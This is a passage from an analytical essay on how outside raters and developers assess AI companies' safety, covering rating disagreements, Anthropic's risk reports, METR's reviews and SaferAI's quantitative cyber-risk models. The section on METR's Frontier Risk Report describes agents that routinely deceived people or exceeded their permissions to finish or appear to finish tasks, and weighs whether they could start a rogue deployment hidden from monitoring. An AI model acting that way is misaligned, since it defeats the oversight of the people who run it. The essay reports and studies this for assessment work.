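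The weights matter less to Meta's position below xAI. The panel scored Meta higher than xAI on Risk Assessment, Current Harms and Existential Safety, but lower on Governance and Accountability and on Information Sharing. Each domain counts for about 17 per cent of the overall score. For Meta to overtake xAI, the weight of Information Sharing would have to fall below 4 per cent, with the difference spread across the other domains. A weight that low would practically remove the domain, which would change the scope of the assessment. The gap between Meta and Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings depends more on the weights. One of the panel's reviewers put more emphasis on risk treatment and governance, reasoning that understanding a risk is of little use if nobody has the power to act on it. If SaferAI had counted only those two dimensions in its December study, Google DeepMind would have scored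 slightly higher than Meta.

The assessments differ most clearly in how they measure openness. In July 2025 the panel gave xAI a C+ for Information Sharing and Meta a D. The transparency index, which covered the same two models, gave Meta 31 points and xAI 14. The panel's indicators include whether a company publishes the standing instructions for its chatbot, which xAI did. Many of the transparency index's indicators concern what goes into building a model, such as training data and computing power.

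The two companies also cooperated with different raters. xAI answered the panel's survey, but Meta did not. Meta submitted its own report to the transparency index, while the Stanford team had to prepare xAI's. Each company did better with the rater it had helped. But Anthropic came first of the five in both assessments without answering the survey or submitting a transparency report, so cooperation is not necessary for a good result.

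Stelling and colleagues argue that the different assessments complement rather than contradict each other, because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. They are right about differences in scope, since a reader can use SaferAI's ratings to learn about promises and the panel's to learn about lobbying. Differences in measurement are harder to reconcile. Two ratings labelled as measures of openness put Meta and xAI in opposite orders, and a reader who sees only the labels would have to check the indicators to know which to believe.

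Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it well in individual categories too. A panel of experts could easily do the same. The July 2025 scores show no strong sign of this for xAI, which received 0 for Risk Assessment and 2.3 for Information Sharing, although different reviewers may have graded the two domains. SaferAI scores one criterion at a time, with a quotation as evidence, which should reduce the influence of a general impression. The risk remains, however, because the same researcher scored many criteria for each company.

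### When experts see a decline and the counts do not

Political scientists disagree about whether judgements and counts can show the same trend. Ratings by country experts, including those of V-Dem, suggest that democracy has declined worldwide in recent years. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) instead used indicators that require little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders obey term limits, and found little evidence of a global decline over the past decade.

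Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. The experts may have become more pessimistic, for example because the news and their colleagues talk so much about democratic decline, and would then rate a country lower today than they would have for the same conduct 15 years ago. Or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that simple counts miss, such as putting pressure on newspaper owners. Little and Meng doubt that subtler methods can explain the whole gap, because leaders who successfully tilted elections in their favour should be losing fewer of them. They accept that democracy may be declining in ways that only judgement can detect, but argue that the existing evidence does not justify saying that it is.

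Knutsen and colleagues (2024), a group of V-Dem researchers, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They argue that the objective indicators cover only part of what democracy means, and that even these involve judgement about what to count. They also found little evidence that growing pessimism among experts had produced the decline. The number of elections that governments lose is a weak test in any case, because an unpopular government may cheat and still lose, and its loss is then counted as a healthy change of power.

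Both sides' arguments also apply to ratings of AI developers. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average panel score of the eight companies rated in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Little and Meng's first explanation would be that the panel had become stricter. But stricter scoring should have lowered most scores, and the changes were very uneven: DeepSeek lost 0.55 and xAI 0.52, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each lost less than 0.1 and Meta gained 0.22. Stricter scoring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the leading companies improved just enough to offset it.

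The V-Dem researchers' point about coverage also applies here. A count of the topics in safety frameworks would have shown progress in the first half of 2026, when leading developers published fuller frameworks, but it would have missed that those developers had weakened their pledges to pause. The panel could consider both changes, and a rubric with a criterion on pausing, such as SaferAI's, can also reflect both.

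The comparison with democracy has limits. V-Dem can compare well over a hundred countries across many decades, while the ratings of AI developers cover about a dozen companies and go back only to 2023. Political scientists can also count election results, which are frequent and public, whereas the catastrophes that raters of AI developers worry about have never happened. And AI developers can change many of the counts within weeks by rewriting their own documents.

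Testers can run new tests on older AI models, as FAR.AI did with Grok 4.3, whereas nobody can hold the 2010 elections again to see whether today's experts would judge them more harshly. If a panel's grade for a company's safeguards falls while the newer model resists the same attacks better than the old one did, the panel has probably become stricter or is worried about something the attacks do not cover. The panel's written comments should show which of these explains the lower grade.

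## What replaces test results that no longer settle the level of risk?

Repeating a test on old and new models is useful only while some of them still fail it. By February 2026, when Anthropic published its first risk report under a new version of its safety policy, it had largely run out of tests for automated research that its models still failed. Automated research means AI systems taking over so much scientific work, especially work on AI itself, that progress becomes dangerously fast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", because the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace its researchers.

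Most of the tests no longer supported that claim. On one set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the set's designer considered equal to an entry-level researcher. In another test, it made a piece of low-level code run 427 times faster using an experimental scaffold, software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make such code 300 times faster. In the model's system card, Anthropic calls its case for ruling out the danger "more tenuous than for any previous model" and bases it mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

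### Sixteen employees and one question

The survey asked 16 employees whether the model had a more than 50 per cent chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five. Several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent with their view of the model, for instance that it could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

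METR, which Anthropic had invited to review this part of the risk report, found that the count was wrong. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct result was 15 answers below 50 per cent and one missing. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, but left it out of an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It dropped a smaller complaint from the update for the same reason. The survey had asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, and the risk report had omitted "modest".

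The other criticisms are in both versions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sorts them by severity:

| Criticism | Severity |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent | Significant |
| People are often poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically while humans still choose its direction | Significant |
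| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

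### How good was the survey as elicitation?

The answer options are the most serious weakness. If all 16 employees had thought the model had a 40 per cent chance of replacing a junior researcher within three months, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported the same result. A 40 per cent chance is far too high to support a rating of "very low". METR recommends adding an option such as "less than 1 per cent" or letting people enter any percentage.

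The follow-up gave employees a chance to correct overestimates of the model that came from misreading the question, but not underestimates that came from the same mistake. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Even so, a fairer procedure would have sent all 16 employees the same clarification and asked each for a second private answer, as the IDEA protocol does.

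The employees also had a stake in the result. Under the policy then in force, crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks from models that pursue their own goals. Employees read in the survey's opening statement that it was a main input to the decision on whether the threshold had been crossed, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". But Anthropic had already promised to write a report on such risks whatever the survey found, which weakened the incentive to answer that the threshold had not been crossed.

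Asking only outsiders would not have been better, since few of them knew the model or the job well enough. Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure teams because the heaviest users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. But the question was about what a model can do with the best tools, and lighter users know less about that. All 16 respondents worked for the same company and probably heard the same news about the model, so their errors may have been similar.

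Even without these problems, 16 people would be too few for a firm conclusion about staff opinion. If the 15 clear answers had come from a random sample, they would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with up to 18 per cent of all technical staff saying yes. A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely, but it would not show whether that opinion was correct.

### What METR found inside four companies

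Besides a survey, METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, relied on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The four companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI agents and how fast their models were improving. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

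The question was whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) divides the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, much as Delaney and colleagues do for internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found under each heading:

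- **Means:** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of how they used agents. Where progress was easy to check, agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves.
- **Motive:** METR collected incidents from public documents, from the companies and from its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power.
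- **Opportunity:** The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, which gave monitors a good chance of noticing a harmful plan.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

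The reassuring half of this verdict depends mainly on the agents' lack of skill at stealth and strategy, so it weakens as models improve. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The worrying half depends on how strongly cheating indicates a motive. An agent that fakes a result to complete a task has shown that it will break rules, but not that it would try to escape supervision for its own sake. METR's word "plausibly" allows for this uncertainty, but one reader may take it to mean a 5 per cent chance and another a 50 per cent chance.

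Saturated tests remain useful in this kind of assessment because a model that passes a test easily has at least the ability it measures. The assessor can then ask whether motive and opportunity are also present. Anthropic's argument about automated research relied on the model lacking the ability, so it could not fall back on a lack of motive or opportunity.

### Why METR did not compare the companies

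The four companies took part voluntarily, and METR made concessions to secure their participation. A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to the conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

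METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with the companies, but it won some independence. Unlike in some earlier arrangements, no company had the right to approve the final industry report.

The right to leave silently could still bias the results. Suppose five companies join and the one with the worst results withdraws. The published report then describes only the four with better results, and readers never learn that there was a fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened, but outsiders would not know if it had.

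Avoiding comparisons also limits who can use the report. A legislator can learn from it that internal agents need better oversight across the industry, but a customer can't learn whether Google or Meta is safer. The Future of Life Institute can rank nine companies because it needs nobody's permission, but its panel cannot inspect their internal models. An assessor with a legal right of access could both inspect the models and rank the companies. In a voluntary scheme, METR could at least report how many of the four companies met each of a few basic standards, without saying which ones. Readers would then know whether one company is much weaker than the verdict on the group suggests.

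### What followed in late 2026

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second report on several companies seems to have appeared by early December. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's new capability tests in November, but these cover public models. METR's other autumn assessments concern Anthropic alone, with terms that differed from one to the next:

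| METR's assessment | Companies | What METR saw | What the companies controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, review of the February risk report | Anthropic | The report, non-public documents and answers to questions | Could redact the review or veto it |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Internal models and non-public information | Could redact their own information or leave silently |
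| Misalignment, review of the August risk report | Anthropic | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could redact the review or veto it |
| Speed of AI research, November | Anthropic | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. If METR's conclusions change between two of these assessments, the reason could therefore be a change in its access or a change at the company.

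The November assessment had the deepest access to a single company, but readers cannot check much of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, though the group believed that Anthropic's rate of improvement had doubled.

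There is also reason to be cautious about staff surveys. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen only 1.9 times as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. But anyone with only the employees' answers would greatly overestimate how much the company's progress had sped up.

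### What developers mean by "low" and "High"

Developers also publish risk levels of their own. OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical, while Anthropic rates risks with phrases such as "very low" and sets separate capability thresholds. These labels describe different things:

| Label | What it describes | Are safeguards included? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical | What a model can do in a given domain | No |
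| Anthropic's capability thresholds | What a model can do, such as replacing an entry-level researcher | No |
| Anthropic's "very low" and "low" | The risk of a catastrophe from the company's models | Yes |

Someone who compared OpenAI's "High" with Anthropic's "low" and concluded that Anthropic was safer would be comparing a capability with a residual risk.

Anthropic's ratings are hard to compare even with one another. In February it rated the risk from automated research "very low", from sabotage by AI models and known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and from novel weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. It attached no probabilities to these phrases. It wrote that the stakes in automated research could be several times those in any other category. If "very low" refers only to probability, automated research could still have the largest expected harm of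 the four.

In an August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed in the report that it had run contractors' exchanges with its models without its bioweapon filters for eleven months, and it downgraded its February verdict on its own safety (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A rating of residual risk can therefore be wrong because a safeguard is not working as the company believes.

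A numerical threshold doesn't always settle the level of risk either. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a LessWrong post on the August report, gives Anthropic's current threshold for AI research as twice the rate of progress before AI assistance. Anthropic said its models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

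METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration has a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a doubling lies well within it. The estimate and the threshold also have different starting points. AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers before October 2025, so a comparison with a period without such help would probably give a higher figure. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review, writing in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

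### Three companies and one kind of attack

The levels differ considerably even within a single domain, such as cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording in three companies' policies. OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. Its Critical level covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or that can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

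Google DeepMind has one cyber level, which applies when a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic has no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described the danger but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

Suppose a developer has a model that can attack reasonably well-protected networks on its own, but gives access only to 20 vetted security firms. The model counts as High under OpenAI's definition, regardless of who can use it. It may not reach the threshold under Google DeepMind's definition, because the vetted firms are unlikely to cause severe harm. Anthropic's policy sets no level at which the company would have to add safeguards.

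Anthropic tests its models' cyber skills and can add safeguards without a formal threshold. Opus 4.6 also saturated these tests, scoring about 100 per cent on one of them. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, has stronger cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8 and weaker ones than Mythos 5. This ranks Anthropic's own models but does not show whether OpenAI would rate any of them High.

### A common minimum

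Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that companies adopt common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them, though any company could still set stricter thresholds. They argue that without a common minimum, a company with weak or vague thresholds can release models faster while claiming to meet similar safety commitments, which pressures its competitors to do the same.

They measure misuse risk as expected harm. For each type of attack, an analyst multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm expected without AI. Another factor adjusts the result for how the developer releases the model. It equals 1 for public access through the developer's service, is lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights.

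In an invented example, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year without AI, and 5 per cent succeed, causing $1 million of damage each, or $500 million in total. With a new model they make 20,000 attempts and 8 per cent succeed, which raises the damage by $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion. Multiplying that increase by a release factor of 0.1 for vetted users or 2 for open weights gives $110 million or $2.2 billion. A threshold of $1 billion would permit access for vetted users without further safeguards, but not the release of open weights. Companies with different policies would get the same answer for the same model if they used the same inputs.

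Agreeing on the inputs is the hard part. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values for attack volumes, success rates and release factors as illustrations that better evidence should replace. Even the present level of harm is uncertain. Their starting estimate of global cybercrime damage is $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An extra $1 billion in damage would be an increase of 0.2 per cent on that estimate, but 6 per cent on the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024.

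Anterola and colleagues consider a common cyber threshold feasible at about OpenAI's High level, which describes roughly the same harm as Google DeepMind's threshold. They see no way at present to set a common threshold at the Critical level, because neither of the other companies has an equivalent. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too limited to support any number.

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm. An auditor would establish the past trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This avoids the need to predict a catastrophe, and they say it covers the language that all three companies already use. But the result depends on which models the auditor can see. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, also quoted by thezvi, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is visible only when unreleased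 models are included. An auditor who tested only public models could therefore miss the change the threshold is meant to detect.

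## Can measurements and expert judgement be joined in one risk estimate?

A harm threshold like the one Anterola and colleagues propose needs figures for how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Benchmarks don't supply these figures. Experts can estimate them, but their estimates need some connection to what the newest models can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that makes this connection explicit. SaferAI, the non-profit that also scores safety frameworks, published it in December 2025, and a companion study applies the method to cyberattacks.

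### From a scenario to a range of damage

The method has six steps:

1. **Choose a scenario.** The analysts specify a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. In cybersecurity, SaferAI's categories allow 560 combinations, so the analysts keep only a few, mostly ones that are realistic and were common in the past.
2. **Split it into parts.** Risk is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the damage per success. The analysts split the probability further into the stages that an attack must get through.
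3. **Estimate each part without AI.** The analysts use past incidents and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures. As a check, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities that it sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. **Link each part to a benchmark.** The tasks should be relevant to the part and easy to rank by difficulty, and the best AI models should still fail many of them.
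5. **Ask how a benchmark result changes each part.** Using the IDEA protocol, experts answer questions such as: if this is the hardest task that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is an attacker with that model to get through this stage? They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. **Combine the answers.** In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for every part from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

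In each draw, the computer takes all its values from the same expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one part may be pessimistic about the others too. If it mixed experts within a draw, high and low values would partly cancel out and the total would look more certain than it is.

The analysts arrange the parts in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, also propose using Bayesian networks to help set risk thresholds.

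### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Each range in brackets has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| | Without AI | With AI | Share of the uncertainty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1,000 (500–2,000) | 1,500 (375–6,000) | 75% |
| Probability of success | 4% (3.2–5%) | 6% (4–9%) | 6% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 ($250,000–$1 million) | $600,000 ($300,000–$1.2 million) | 19% |
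| Damage per year | $20 million ($7–55 million) | $54 million ($11–268 million) | |

With AI, the best guesses give 1,500 × 0.06 × $600,000 = $54 million a year, which is $34 million more than without it. A simulation would produce the ranges in the last row if the inputs varied independently and each was equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. Multiplying the three lowest values and then the three highest would give a much wider range, from $4.5 million to $648 million. The simulation's range is narrower because the three guesses are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction.

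Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of attempts. Knowing the exact probability of success would hardly narrow the range with AI, from $11–268 million to $11–254 million, while knowing the exact number of attempts would narrow it to $24–121 million. In this example, better records of how often criminals attack would therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than a better test of the AI model's skill.

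The $54 million figure is the median of the simulated results, and their average is about $87 million. The average is higher because damage can exceed the median by far more than it can fall below it. An insurer that based its premiums on the median would lose money in the long run.

The result also depends on treating the inputs as independent. More criminals may attack when attacks are more likely to succeed. If attempts and success rose and fell together perfectly, the top of the range would be $369 million instead of $268 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method omits this connection. They also expect the method to underestimate the total when a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling such extremes separately.

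### Five experts and one stage of an attack

SaferAI tried linking benchmarks to risk in a pilot in March 2025. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts about one stage of an imagined attack on a large company, the stage in which a criminal group tries to create working malicious software. Forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. The experts estimated how much this would rise if the group used an AI model that could solve tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles. They were shown five of the tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between seven minutes and five and a half hours.

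Twenty experts received invitations and seven completed the workshop. The researchers excluded two of them for misunderstanding the question. On average, the experts thought that the AI models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35 per cent, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65 per cent.

The experts worked in two groups, which reached very different views. These are the five remaining experts' estimates for the fourth task:

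| Expert | Group | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |

The average after discussion is 48 per cent, but none of the five experts gave a figure close to that. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, but the average difference between the groups grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Expert 3's first estimate was closer to Group B's than to the rest of Group A's, and Expert 3 might have ended up near 33 per cent in Group B. With so few people, the result may depend heavily on how they were grouped.

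The groups disagreed about how to interpret the benchmark. Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that puzzles are neat and isolated while real attacks are messy, so success at puzzles is weak evidence of success in attacks. More puzzles of the same kind would not settle this disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to real use, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

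Other difficulties had simpler causes. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. They asked how strong the victim's defences were, how much time the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Some also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

### What the full method found

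The December study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), covers nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple fraud to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. These experts estimated only one scenario, the extortion of small companies, because its ten parts, each assessed at five levels of AI ability, required about 50 estimates from each person. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, that scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model instead of the panel.

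In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of late 2025 raised the expected damage. A model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks would raise it considerably more. None of the four main inputs was the largest contributor in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest in any.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and the extortion of large companies, AI appeared to lower the damage. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the calculation. For quantities such as damage, the average is

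(lowest possible value + 4 × best guess + highest possible value) / 6

Suppose the best guess of the damage without AI is $2 million, with a range from $1 million to $60 million, which gives an average of $11.5 million. If the estimate with AI has the same best guess but a range of only $1 million to $5 million, the average falls to $2.3 million, as if AI had prevented four-fifths of the damage. The language model often gave ranges that were too narrow, so the two falls are weak evidence that AI hampers attackers.

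The human panel also had problems. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the estimate without AI, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as people might if they knew that others disagreed. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and disagreed more when the AI model was assumed to be more capable.

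That growth matters because AI has advanced quickly. For "current" AI, the study used systems that solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. By February 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated the company's own cyber tests. The study's estimates for a model that solves every task may now be more relevant, but the experts were least certain about them.

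A risk estimate can also start from a real-world ability instead of a test score. Halstead and Righetti's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* does this using a 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. It estimates how much additional damage would result if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to complete the hardest step in creating a destructive self-spreading program. This avoids the argument over what a puzzle score means, but someone still has to judge whether a particular AI model gives attackers that ability.

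### Language models as simulated experts

To simulate a panel, researchers give a language model the same briefing as human experts and run it several times under different professional profiles, such as a malware analyst or a threat intelligence analyst. The December study used five profiles, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the scenario that the human panel also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI raises the total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

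Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly. They added rounds in which a language model acting as mediator summarised the panel's answers and reasons before the simulated experts revised their estimates. Nobody knows the true probability of the attacks in question, so the researchers first asked the panel to estimate something they could check, one AI system's score on a security benchmark, given the other systems' scores.

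On three benchmarks, estimates from panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. The panels were much worse at stating their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

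A second test removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark, and the correlations fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Restoring the systems' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark made little difference. The panels evidently used what they knew about each AI system, as a good estimator should. But knowing that one AI system is better than another is very different from knowing about criminals, and the test can't show that the panels know anything about how many will attack next year.

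Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with people, including the two groups from SaferAI's pilot. The human groups differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from Group A by only 5.0 points, so it must have differed from Group B by at least 11.6. Agreement with Group A is evidence of accuracy only if Group A was right, and nobody knows whether it was. Claude Opus 4.1's panel gave higher estimates than GPT-5.1's and differed from Group A by 12.8 points.

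The simulated experts' opinions also vary less than their profiles suggest. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced the December study's panel, different profiles on the same language model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, and by only 0.5 after seeing a summary of one another's answers. The same profile on different language models still differed by 4.4 points. Five profiles on one model are therefore closer to one expert asked five times than to five experts, and a small spread between them is little indication of how certain the answer is.

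Even when people and language models agree closely, both may be repeating the same mistaken assumption, because the models learn from the reports and articles that specialists write and read. Murray and colleagues concede that two methods may agree and both be wrong, and Lorenz and Fritz say that their own tests can't provide final proof. The two projects also aren't fully independent, since Fritz co-wrote the December study.

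Simulated panels are more useful for finding faults in the questions. In one case, both panels estimated that victims pay far less than the human experts did. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had included victims who pay nothing in the average, although the question was about those who pay. When the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's panel came within 6 per cent of the human median. But they had looked for the fault because the answers disagreed, and a similar fault could easily go unnoticed where the answers happen to match. A fairer procedure would check the reasoning behind the answers to a random selection of questions.

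### Could the method compare developers?

As published, SaferAI's method can't rank AI companies. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI model's dangerous abilities, because they have bypassed its safeguards or modified an open model. Two companies whose models solve the same benchmark tasks would therefore get the same estimate, even if one published its model's weights and the other served only vetted customers.

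Safeguards would affect the probability that an attacker gets access to the AI model's abilities. The pilot separated this from the probability that an attacker with access succeeds, and the experts estimated only the probability of success. To rate a developer, an assessor would need to estimate access too. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to defeat each model's safeguards would help, but someone would have to judge how many criminals would pay that much.

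The result would also depend on other companies' models. In the worked example, AI adds $34 million of damage a year. Suppose all the attackers use one company's model, and its safeguards stop 80 per cent of them from using it. If those attackers carry on without AI, the model adds only about $7 million. If they switch to an equally capable model with no safeguards, the first company's safeguards prevent none of the $34 million. An assessor has to decide which case is more realistic before comparing the two companies.

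Developers alone have most of the remaining information, such as how often people get past their filters. Their internal use of AI is even harder to include because the scenarios cover outsiders misusing a model, not AI systems acting against their developer's wishes. The risks from such systems have no "without AI" baseline, and SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to them.

A comparison needs less information than a full estimate, though. If the same criminals would use either company's model for the same kind of attack, the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same for both companies, and errors in them cancel out. In the worked example, these two inputs account for 94 per cent of the uncertainty. The assessor could then say that one company's model adds twice as much risk as the other's without knowing whether the totals are $10 million and $20 million or $100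 million and $200 million. This fails if the models attract different attackers, as they might if one model is open.

### False precision and correctable assumptions

An estimate of $54 million looks like a measurement even when every input is a guess. Murray and colleagues currently advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. Publishing ranges helps, but a range covers only the uncertainty that the analysts put into the calculation.

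One critic argued in the comments on SaferAI's post that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree with how the organisers combine the answers, and the calculation hides this. The critic also listed effects that SaferAI's models leave out: profitable attacks attract more attackers, victims who lose money improve their defences, and defenders can use AI to find their own weaknesses. Accounting for any of these could change the total more than a better estimate of one stage would. The critic would therefore ask experts directly how much yearly damage they expect from a given AI model.

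SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer. Experts who estimate only the total may each have a different scenario in mind, and their answers don't show which stage of an attack defenders should concentrate on. The researchers cited older studies in which splitting a question improved the estimates, but admitted that this may not hold for their kind of model. They agreed that the biggest drawback for now is probably that their models are static. A single figure for attacks per attacker doesn't capture how things might change after a first attack.

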